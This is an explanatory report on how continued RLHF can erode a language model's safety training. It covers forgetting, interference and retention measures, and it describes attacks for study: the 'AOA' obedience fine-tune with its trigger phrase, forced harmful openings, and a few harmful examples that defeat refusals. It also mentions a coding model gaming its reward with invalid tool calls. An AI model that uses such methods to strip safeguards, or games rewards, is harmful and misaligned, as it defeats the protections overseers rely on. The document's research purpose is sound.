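# Forgetting and retention of safety training when RLHF continues on new prompts

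## How a model receives safety training and is then updated on new prompts

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and to avoid toxic, deceptive or dangerous output. Much of it relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's responses and the developer trains the model towards the kind they preferred. After release, developers gather new prompts and ratings, often from the product's own users, and train the model again. This later training can unintentionally weaken the earlier safety training, even when the new prompts have nothing to do with safety. Researchers call a sharp loss of earlier learned behaviour catastrophic forgetting. It differs from a change that the new ratings reward, such as greater compliance when raters prefer it, though the two can look alike in the model's behaviour.

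### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A base model completes the sentence and then adds the kind of metadata common on web pages. Given the same opening, Tülu 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, names George W. Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

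The classic recipe for post-training comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes its three steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), contractors wrote example responses to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the base model to reproduce them.

The second step produces a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs. For a prompt x with a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, training minimises

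$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gap between two scores thus stands for the odds that a person would prefer one response to the other. A gap of zero means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means about 73 percent, a gap of 2 about 88 percent. The human judgements behind these scores are noisy: OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons.

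The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores each response, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. At this stage researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

### The objective

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, write the standard RLHF objective in a form equivalent to this:

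$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

π is the policy, D is the collection of training prompts, x is a prompt from D, and y is a response generated by the policy. 𝔼 means an average, so the first term is the average reward. The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the policy moves away from the reference model π_ref, a fixed copy of the model usually taken before reinforcement learning began. For InstructGPT, π_ref was the SFT model.

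KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For one prompt, it is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's probability for it, averaged over the responses the policy gives. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. For example, if "refuse" and "comply" are the only possible responses to a dangerous request, and the reference model refuses 99 times in 100 while the trained policy refuses 90 times in 100, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01), or about 0.14.

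The larger β is, the more strongly the penalty keeps the policy near the reference model. Meta used a β of 0.01 for the smaller versions of its Llama 2 chat model and 0.005 for the larger ones, according to *Llama 2* (2023). At a β of 0.01, the drop from 99 to 90 refusals reduces the reward by 0.0014 points. Meta had rescaled its rewards to a standard spread, so this penalty is tiny, and a modest reward for complying would outweigh it. Developers introduced the penalty to discourage the policy from drifting toward responses that score well but that people dislike, not to protect refusals. A policy that strays far enough from the reference model will find such responses because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement.

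Several algorithms pursue this objective or something close to it:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the one behind InstructGPT, favours responses that beat a second network's estimate of the expected reward, and clips its updates to discourage large jumps in probability.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the second network: it samples several responses to one prompt and compares each with the group's average.
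- Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy straight on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.
- Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), as *InstructionCP* (2024) summarises it, needs only a label for each response, desirable or undesirable, which makes it a natural fit for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

### What safety training adds

Developers have to build safety into the training deliberately, through the prompts they choose and the responses they reward, because the objective has no safety term.

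In experiments that Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers produced two kinds of comparison. For helpfulness, they sought help with ordinary tasks and marked the more helpful response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming, and marked the more harmful response. Anthropic then trained reward models on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness data in steps of 10 percent, holding the total at 42,000 comparisons. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data did significantly worse than chance at picking out the less harmful response, which means they tended to score the more harmful one higher. A developer who fitted a new reward model to helpfulness ratings alone could therefore end up rewarding the policy for complying with dangerous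 requests.

Too much weight on harmlessness also causes problems, because a flat refusal is easy to learn and is enough to score well on red-teaming prompts. At an earlier stage of the same project, many of Anthropic's RLHF policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Anthropic partly fixed this by raising the share of helpfulness prompts during RLHF. Safety training now commonly includes harmless prompts for this reason. Sabbaghi and colleagues, for example, used 1,000 harmful prompts with a reward for safety and 1,000 harmless ones with a reward for helpfulness.

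Meta built two reward models for Llama 2, one for safety and one for helpfulness. A response received the safety score if its prompt was tagged as likely to draw an unsafe response, or if the safety model scored the response below 0.15. Otherwise it received the helpfulness score. On Meta's own test set, the 0.15 threshold caught 55 percent of unsafe responses. The tags were therefore important, because an unsafe response to an untagged prompt had a fair chance of being scored on helpfulness alone.

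The instructions to labelers also matter. During training, OpenAI asked InstructGPT's labelers to prioritise helpfulness to the user. It asked them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

### Three ways to train a model again

A further round of training needs new prompts, many of which come from users, and new judgements of the model's replies. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users' prompts, and Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. The developer must also decide which version of the model to start from and which data to include, and the risk to earlier safety training depends heavily on both choices.

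To update a model, the developer trains the current version further on the new batch. Wolfe's *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs* calls this general pattern batch-incremental learning: the model trains on one batch, then the next, and trains on old data again only if someone has stored it. Forgetting is unlikely when the new data resemble the old but very likely when they differ. Each round also starts with any changes the previous one made to the model's refusals, so losses can build up. The clearest published examples are successive training stages within a single release. Tülu 3 went through SFT, then training on about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with a check such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

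A developer can go back to a base or SFT model and train it on old and new data together. Anthropic did this in 2022. It used its best policy to collect new comparisons, mixed them with the existing ones, and trained new reward models and policies ("we retrain a new model per iteration"). Later rounds cannot overwrite earlier ones because each starts from parameters that the earlier rounds did not change. Wolfe treats joint training on all the data as the upper bound for other methods. Safety can still suffer if harmful prompts become a smaller share of the data as it grows, or if newer ratings contradict older ones.

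Restarting from the base model preserves only the behaviors that the training pool covers, as Meta found with Llama 2. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions, and a remark in *Llama 2* indicates that each started from the base model. The early versions used rejection sampling, which trains a model on the best of several sampled responses. The third version used only samples from the second, and it got worse at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added top samples from all earlier versions, which fixed the problem. The evidence is thin because Meta noticed the loss by reading outputs and gave no figures. It also concerns poetry rather than safety, though nothing about the mechanism is specific to rhyme.

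Meta combined the approaches in Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds of training. In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but used only the latest batches to train the policy with DPO.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. It was published after OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too eager to please. It reports five major updates in about a year, each with new post-training. OpenAI describes taking a pre-trained base model, applying SFT and then running reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including safety. Each update therefore seems to start again from a base model, but the post does not specify how much data carries over from one update to the next.

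The training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, alternated SFT and reinforcement learning. Although the model is well documented, sources disagree about where its second SFT stage started. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that it started from the base model, while the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that it continued from the previous checkpoint. Both place safety training in the last stage, so no later stage could weaken it before release.

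Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates two of its models almost continuously from live traffic. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process for its coding model, Composer. Cursor serves the current version to users, turns their reactions into rewards, updates all the weights, tests for regressions and releases the result, as often as every five hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours for the company's autocomplete model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. They call the approach unusual because most other providers train on static datasets or pay labelers, and release a new model every few months.

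Frequent updating keeps each update accurate, because the training data come from nearly the same model that is learning from them. But each version gets only a few hours of scrutiny, and a flaw in the reward affects the product immediately. For example, Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so these calls were never penalised. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor caught this and now counts these calls as failures. A drop in refusals would be harder to notice, because regression tests cover only the behaviours their designers thought to include.

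Beyond these cases, little information is public, so outsiders can seldom tell which design produced a given update. The textbook notes that by 2026 leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, and that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), an attempt to reproduce repeated RLHF in the open, also lacked full details for Claude and Llama 2. *ACLArena* (2026) points out that recent technical reports on AI agents also give few training details and rarely compare alternatives under controlled conditions.

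### Why a new batch may contain no harmful requests

People mostly ask chatbots for ordinary things. When OpenAI's contractors sorted the InstructGPT prompts by use, 45.6 percent were requests to generate text, 12.4 percent were open questions, 11.2 percent were brainstorming, 8.4 percent were chat and 6.6 percent were rewriting. The categories do not show how many requests were harmful, but nothing in them suggests a large share. To collect safety data, by contrast, Anthropic had crowdworkers deliberately attack the model, and Meta told its safety annotators to write adversarial prompts.

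Suppose, for illustration, that one user prompt in a thousand is harmful. A batch of 512 prompts, the size Meta used for each PPO iteration on Llama 2, would then contain no harmful requests about 60 percent of the time. Some training stages exclude harmful requests altogether. The reinforcement learning stage of Tülu 3 used about 10,000 prompts, all of them mathematical.

When a batch contains no harmful requests, the policy gets no reward for continuing to refuse them. The KL penalty doesn't cover refusals either, because it is averaged over the batch's own prompts and doesn't measure changes in the answers to other prompts.

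## What it means for a model to forget its safety training

Cognitive scientists observed catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, in the 1980s. It happens because a neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of parameters.

### The original experiments

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the problem in a 1989 experiment, described in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999). They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Correct answers to the old sums fell from 100 percent to 20 percent within five learning trials, to 1 percent after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid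 loss of well-learned material in other networks and tried several variants of the design without solving the problem.

Forgetting in neural networks is called "catastrophic" in contrast to forgetting in people. In an older experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded gradually, whereas the network's collapsed. By that standard, a model whose refusal rate falls by two percentage points in a round of training has forgotten some of its safety training, but not catastrophically.

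Any learning system must change enough to learn new things without losing what it already knows, a trade-off researchers call the stability–plasticity problem. French traces catastrophic forgetting to shared parameters, which also let a network generalise to inputs it was not trained on. Early remedies that reduced the sharing often made generalisation worse. Safety training also depends on generalisation, because a developer can show a model only a sample of harmful requests.

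### Four explanations for a less safe model

Suppose a model refused 95 of 100 harmful requests before an update and refuses 80 afterwards. The drop has at least four possible explanations, and each requires a different test.

- **The behaviour is erased.** The parameters no longer hold what safety training put there. Restoring refusals should then take about as much training as a model with no safety training would need.
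- **The behaviour is intact but no longer triggered.** The model could still refuse, but harmful requests no longer set off the refusal. A few examples should restore it, even for kinds of request that the examples do not cover.
- **The new reward pays for the opposite.** Raters preferred compliance and the policy moved towards it. To check, a developer can have the new reward model score a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request. A higher score for the compliant answer points to reward-driven change.
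- **The model is unchanged and a clever prompt gets past it.** Such a prompt is called a jailbreak. The test is to give it to the version from before the update, several times and with the same settings. If that version complies just as often, the update is not to blame.

Anthropic's early experiments showed that a reward model trained only on helpfulness ratings tends to score the more harmful response higher, but those scores directly affect refusals only if the batch contains harmful requests. The reward test therefore needs a second step, and a developer could repeat the round with those requests removed. If refusals still decline, the reward for answering harmful requests cannot be the whole explanation.

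It is harder to tell whether a behaviour has been erased or just hasn't been triggered. The oldest test is relearning time, and psychologists call the time saved in relearning "savings". According to French, networks that seemed to have lost everything could often relearn it very quickly, though later work found cases in which they could not.

### Spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) applied the relearning test to language models in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They thought it implausible that a few examples could cancel safety training on more than 100,000. They proposed that new training often disrupts how a model applies its knowledge to a task but leaves the knowledge in place, and they called the resulting drop in performance spurious forgetting.

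Their safety experiment used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which at first refused every request they tried from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. They trained it for ten steps on ten examples with no openly toxic content, in which the model calls itself AOA, an "absolutely obedient agent", and carries out instructions such as writing something funny about cats. The jailbreak rate, the share of harmful instructions that the model failed to refuse, rose from 0 to 99.80 percent. They then had the original model write refusals to ten harmful instructions from outside AdvBench, and trained the damaged model on these examples. The jailbreak rate fell to 0.77 percent.

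A second experiment tested whether knowledge survives. Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of them, then on questions about the same people, and finally on questions about 20,000 others. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within 150 steps. They then retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Nobody can work out one person's birthday from another's, so correct answers on the untrained half had to come from facts the model still held. Accuracy on that half was close to 100 percent for a model retrained after the first 150 steps and 96 percent for one retrained at the end of the new task.

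In a third experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in sequence. Its score at classifying the tone of financial discussions was 71 percent just after it learned the task. The score fell to zero after training on science questions, then rebounded to 62 percent after training on an unrelated arithmetic task. The study does not show that training on an unrelated task also restores refusals.

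The safety result is weaker evidence of retention than the result with invented biographies. Much the same refusal fits almost any harmful request, so a model could learn to refuse from ten examples even if it had retained nothing. The safety experiment lacked the control that would settle this, in which a model with no earlier safety training is trained on the same ten refusals.

Its test prompts also all began with "AOA, execute my instruction:", the phrase from the obedience examples. The 99.80 percent figure therefore describes the model's behaviour after a trigger phrase, and the model might have responded quite differently to harmful requests without it. A low jailbreak rate also does not prove a full recovery, because a model that refused everything would score zero. One of the ten restorative examples is a refusal to explain how to evict a tenant legally, so the restored model may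 refuse some harmless requests. Finally, the experiment used supervised fine-tuning on examples chosen to produce obedience, which differs considerably from RLHF on ordinary prompts.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, restored refusals by training models on a single example, a question about bypassing security checks followed by a two-sentence refusal. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on database queries, a harmless task, had raised its attack success rate, the share of malicious instructions it did not refuse, from 1.5 to 18.5 percent. Training on the one refusal then lowered the rate to 0. The rate rose from 23.6 to 34.5 percent and then fell to 17.0 percent for Mistral 7B, and rose from 12.1 to 27.0 percent and then fell to 9.7 percent for Qwen2.5 7B.

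All three models ended up safer than they had been at the start. If the example had only uncovered the old behaviour, the rates should have returned to roughly their starting levels, so it seems to have taught the models some new refusing as well. That is a problem for rules of thumb such as the one in *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), where 50 to 100 examples often suffice to reverse spurious forgetting and true forgetting needs extensive retraining. Without a control, the recovery of refusals after a few examples is weak evidence that the forgetting was spurious.

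### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read these activations, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in eight chat models. They then applied the unchanged probes to 138 versions of the models fine-tuned on benign data such as general instructions, programming exercises and math word problems.

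In 84 of the 138 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Yet at the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7 percent of the harmful ones. Slightly later, at the last token before the answer begins, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38 percent of the original separation, compared with 87 percent for versions whose refusals did not weaken.

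The models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which rules out one kind of erasure but doesn't establish that everything safety training added was intact. A model with no safety training may also distinguish a request for a bomb recipe from a request for a cake recipe, because its training text covered both. Safety training has to connect that distinction to a refusal, and that connection may have weakened. Cao and colleagues note that a probe shows what information the activations contain, not whether the model uses it.

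Harmful training data may do deeper damage. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), fine-tuning on such data lowered the probability that a response opened with a refusal from 0.52–0.92, depending on the model, to 0.03–0.07. The internal directions associated with harmfulness rotated by an average of 54.4 degrees. Cao and colleagues used a different measure, so the two results are not directly comparable.

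A more direct test is to change the model's activations. Earlier research found a single direction that controlled refusal in 13 open models. Removing it nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, and adding it produced refusals. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes extracting the direction again after later training and checking whether it still has these effects. If it does, the mechanism for refusing has survived. The paper also notes that the single-direction account is contested, because other researchers have found several directions or a more distributed representation.

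Changing the prompt can reveal a hidden ability too. In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled questions that models answered correctly before further training but incorrectly afterward. Adding meaningless suffixes to the instructions recovered about 90 percent of the lost answers. This is good evidence for ordinary tasks, but it would be weaker for refusals because the researchers found the suffixes with an automated search that others use to build jailbreaks. A search that can force compliance might also force a refusal.

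Erasure and loss of access can occur together. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found that training on new facts can shift a model's representations of old facts in a common direction, which hides them, while slower damage to individual facts accumulates. In OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, old facts became accessible again without retraining on them, but only when the new facts were arbitrary, such as random employers for invented people. When the new facts followed a pattern, as when the type of product hints at its manufacturer, the old facts stayed hidden. Removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored most of them. The study covered facts, not refusals, but if refusals behave similarly, further training on users' prompts, which are full of patterns, might never restore them.

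### Measuring retention

Retention is how much of a safety behaviour, measured before a round, is still there after it. For a score where higher is safer, it can be written as

$$R=\frac{s_{\text{after}}}{s_{\text{before}}}$$

If a model refuses 98 percent of harmful requests before a round and 90 percent afterward, its retention is about 0.92, but the share of harmful requests it fails to refuse has risen fivefold, from 2 to 10 percent. Both raw scores are therefore worth reporting. A model that was unsafe to begin with can have high retention and still be unsafe. Ministral 8B, one of the models Cao and colleagues tested, complied with 24.3 percent of harmful requests before any fine-tuning.

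Researchers use several kinds of measure for s, and each covers only part of what people mean by safety:

- HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests. The refusal rate on it is the share that the model declines.
- StrongREJECT scores the content of an answer. A refusal receives 0, and other answers score up to 1 depending on how specific and convincing the harmful help is. Lower is safer.
- Toxicity classifiers rate text for insults, threats and hateful language, whether or not the user asked for anything harmful.
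- Needless-refusal tests such as XSTest use harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a computer program). Here a refusal is a mistake.

The invented figures below show how a model can keep one kind of safety and lose another.

| Measure | Before | Update A | Update B | Update C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
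| Average StrongREJECT score | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Harmless requests refused | 5% | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Toxic replies in ordinary chat | 1% | 1% | 1% | 6% |

After update A, the model still refuses 90% of harmful requests, but its answers to the other 10% have become much more useful to a criminal, with their average score rising from 0.2 to 0.9. Update B makes the model refuse every harmful request, but also many harmless ones. Update C doesn't change how often the model refuses harmful or harmless requests, but makes it ruder in ordinary conversation. A test made up only of harmful requests might miss this change.

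*Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports a case similar to update B. After fine-tuning, one model's refusal rate on harmful prompts reached 100 percent, but its rate of needless refusals on XSTest also rose, from 2.8 to 15.6 percent.

The way researchers label answers also affects the result. Cao and colleagues had separate labels for refusals, compliance, incoherent text and deflections, such as a lecture or a safe alternative. A jailbreak rate that counts everything except a refusal as a failure would count a safe alternative as a loss of safety. They also found that harmful compliance varied by a median of 5 percentage points, and by as much as 26, when they repeated the same fine-tuning with different random seeds. A change of a few points after a single training run could therefore easily be noise.

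### The erosion argument

The case that continued RLHF can wear away safety training without anyone intending it rests on four premises:

1. The new prompts do not exercise safety, because few or none of them are harmful.
2. Updates on these prompts alter the model's answers to other prompts, including harmful ones.
3. The alteration tends toward less safe answers.
4. Nothing corrects the loss before the next round.

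If all four premises hold, a model becomes less safe over successive rounds even if no rater prefers a harmful answer. The premises cover forgetting, whether the safe behaviour is erased or merely hidden, but not jailbreaks of an unchanged model or rewards that favour compliance.

Whether the first premise holds depends on the developer, who can add harmful prompts to any batch. Results from Cao and colleagues support the second, since training on benign data changed how their models answered harmful requests, but they used supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF.

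The third premise is less certain, because a side effect could go either way. In the same experiments, general instructions from the Alpaca dataset weakened refusals in all 21 of the main fine-tuning runs that used it, while mathematical and medical questions mostly changed them by no more than a few points. *Spectral Unforgetting* reports cases in which fine-tuning improved a safety measure. Still, one general reason to expect a decline is that a model that already refuses 99 percent of harmful requests can hardly improve but could get much worse.

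The fourth premise depends on the order of training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a LessWrong essay, argues that current safety measures have a "last-mover advantage" and that continual learning removes it. A developer can keep that advantage by ending every round with fresh safety training. The fourth premise then holds only if this training does not restore everything that was lost.

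## How learning on new prompts changes answers to other prompts

A language model answers every prompt with the same parameters, so an update made for one prompt also changes the answers to others. Researchers call this effect interference. The argument that continued RLHF erodes safety training depends on interference changing the answers to harmful requests.

### A worked example

Take a model far simpler than any chatbot. It represents each prompt x as a vector of features φ(x) with length one, and multiplies those features by a set of weights w to get a "comply" score. The logistic function σ turns the score into the probability that the model complies rather than refuses:

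$$s(x)=w\cdot\varphi(x),\qquad P(\text{comply}\mid x)=\sigma\big(s(x)\big)$$

Suppose the model complies with a certain harmful prompt 1 percent of the time, a score of about −4.6. A new, harmless prompt shares some of its features, perhaps a request for step-by-step instructions. The overlap between the two vectors, φ(new) · φ(harmful), is 0.6, on a scale where 0 means that updates on one prompt have no effect on the other and 1 means that the model cannot tell the prompts apart.

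Each update raises the comply score on the new prompt by 0.1. The most direct way to do this is to add a tenth of the new prompt's features to the weights:

$$w\leftarrow w+0.1\,\varphi(\text{new})$$

The harmful prompt's score depends on the same weights, so it rises by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, even though the prompt is not in the training data.

| Updates | Compliance with the harmful prompt, overlap 0.6 | Compliance with the harmful prompt, overlap 0.1 |
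|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 17% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 80% | 2.7% |

The score rises by the same amount at every update, but compliance barely increases at first. A developer who tested the model after ten updates would probably attribute the increase from 1 to 1.8 percent to noise.

Overlap can also be negative. With an overlap of −0.6, the same 100 updates would reduce compliance with the harmful prompt to about 0.0025 percent, so interference does not necessarily make a model less safe.

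The example omits several factors. A real batch contains many prompts, and their effects on a given harmful request may partly cancel. Training also changes the network's features, so the overlaps change too. A KL penalty would limit how far the new prompt's score could rise, which would indirectly limit the rise in the harmful request's score.

The most questionable simplification is the assumption of a constant push towards compliance. A chat model already answers almost every harmless prompt, so rewarding it for answering can barely make it more compliant. The push would have to come from something else, such as lower ratings for needless refusals or higher ratings for direct answers.

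In a real network, gradients take the place of the feature vectors. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise some quantity fastest. If g_new is the gradient of the training objective on a new example, and g_harm is the gradient of the comply score on a harmful prompt, then a small step of size η along g_new changes that comply score by approximately

$$\eta\,\lVert g_{\text{new}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{harm}}\rVert\,\cos\theta$$

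where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An example can therefore do more damage because its gradient is large or because it points in an unlucky direction.

### Missing rehearsal

Reinforcement learning can penalize only the responses a model generates during training (the on-policy data). Once the model stops giving bad responses, the reward no longer suppresses them. If interference then makes bad responses more likely, training doesn't correct this until the model starts producing them again.

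*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for this dependence on frequency. Under GRPO, the algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, a behaviour that appears in a fraction p of responses receives a push per batch of

$$\Delta\theta=\kappa\eta\cdot p\cdot\bar{A}$$

where Ā is the behaviour's average advantage, meaning how much better or worse than the rest of their group those responses score, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. For the same advantage, a behaviour in 1 percent of responses gets a twentieth of the push that it would get at 20 percent.

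Adding harmful prompts to the batch helps less when the model already refuses almost all of them. Suppose a model refuses 99 percent of the time and GRPO samples eight responses to each harmful prompt. In about 92 percent of groups, all eight responses will be refusals. If the reward depends only on whether the model refused, every response in such a group gets the same score and the model learns nothing from that group.

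In the worked example, interference raised the harmful prompt's score by 0.06 per update, however rarely the model complied. Suppose the batch now also includes harmful prompts, and the correction from them lowers the score by three times the share of responses that comply. At 2 percent compliance, the correction is 3 × 0.02 = 0.06, which offsets the rise. The score rises when compliance is below 2 percent and falls when it is above, so compliance settles near 2 percent rather than reaching zero.

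Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) found something similar with video games. In *Trial without Error*, they tried to train an agent to play a game without ever taking an action they had defined as catastrophic. In Pong, this was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. For about four hours, a person watched the agent play, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and penalized the agent. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person and take over the supervision. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe in Pong, but the agent kept attempting them long after it had mastered the game.

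To find out why, they turned learning off. They also tried making the agent deterministic, so that it always took its most probable action.

| Agent | Attempted catastrophes per episode, learning on | Attempted catastrophes per episode, learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Samples its actions | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always takes the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Turning learning off cut attempts at catastrophic actions by three quarters in the agent that sampled its actions, and to zero in the deterministic agent. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the agent was forgetting. Even after the ordinary agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. When they removed the Blocker and left only the penalties, the agent never stopped causing catastrophes, even though each penalty was larger than any reward it could win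 in a game.

The agent that kept learning but never sampled an unlikely action had the highest rate in the table, 0.079. A lack of rehearsal would explain this. The agent doesn't try a catastrophic action until it has become the top choice, so it gets no penalty while the action is slowly becoming more probable.

One weakness of the comparison between learning on and off is that, if the probability of a catastrophic action swings so widely, the result for a frozen agent depends on when the researchers froze it. The Pong agent was also a small network trained from scratch, whereas a chat model starts from broad pretraining that may make its behaviour more stable. But the Pong agent was better protected in one respect, because every attempt at a catastrophic action brought a penalty and a chance to relearn. A language model gets neither in a round with no harmful prompts.

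### Harmless examples and the first few words

The best-known evidence that training on harmless data can weaken refusals comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the responses for harmfulness on a five-point scale. After training on Alpaca, the share of responses rated most harmful rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama and from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5. Dolly had much the same effect. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful responses.

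These increases are much larger than the differences that Cao and colleagues typically saw between repeated runs, but they don't show how harmless examples weaken refusals. The training was also supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF, and nearly all the example answers did what the user asked. Training on such answers may create the push towards compliance that the worked example assumed.

A year later, Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed a possible mechanism in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. They tested the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training and gave harmful answers to about 69 percent of harmful instructions. When they forced its responses to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to about 2 percent. The base model had already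 learned from its training text how such a sentence continues, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making that opening likely.

A safety-trained chat model that was forced to begin with the first ten tokens of a harmful answer went on to give harmful content about half the time. Fine-tuning the model on 100 harmful examples changed the probabilities of the opening tokens most, and six updates raised the attack success rate from 1.5 to 87.9 percent.

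If this account is right, it suggests why interference would affect refusals so easily. Every response needs an opening, whether the prompt is harmful or not. An update that makes "Here are" more likely to start a recipe may also make it more likely to start instructions for a weapon. The probe results from Cao and colleagues also fit this account, because the separation between harmful and harmless requests shrank at the point just before the response begins.

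The forced-opening test cannot show how much safety training a weakened model has kept, because even a base model can continue "I cannot" with a proper refusal. The study's main experiments also used chat models from 2023 and 2024 that begin their answer immediately. Many current models write out their reasoning first, so the choice to refuse may come well before the first word the user sees. The account also applies more naturally to refusals than to toxic language, since a rude reply in ordinary conversation can begin like any other.

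### A pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024). They argued that language models are elastic: safety training and similar methods stretch a model away from the behaviour it learned in pretraining, and further training lets it spring back. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, summarise the idea as a force:

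$$F\;\propto\;|D|\cdot\Delta\mathrm{KL}$$

|D| is the size of a dataset the model was trained on, and ΔKL is the change in the KL divergence between the model and that dataset's distribution. The theory treats a language model as a compressor of its training data. When later training disturbs the model, its fit to a small dataset worsens more than its fit to a large one. Pretraining data vastly outnumber safety data, so the model should tend far more strongly towards its pretrained behaviour than towards its safety-trained behaviour.

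Ji and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of desirable text, such as safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on small amounts of the opposite. Models with more of the desirable training started out better but deteriorated faster before the decline slowed. The effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining.

However, the experiment has a simpler explanation. A model that starts further from the new data has a higher loss on it, so its loss can fall further, and its first updates will be larger because its predictions are more wrong. The second stage also trained the models directly towards the undesirable behaviour, so it didn't show that a model would move that way on its own. Pretraining text contributes no gradient in the later batches because it isn't in them, so any pull from pretraining must come from the state in which it left the parameters.

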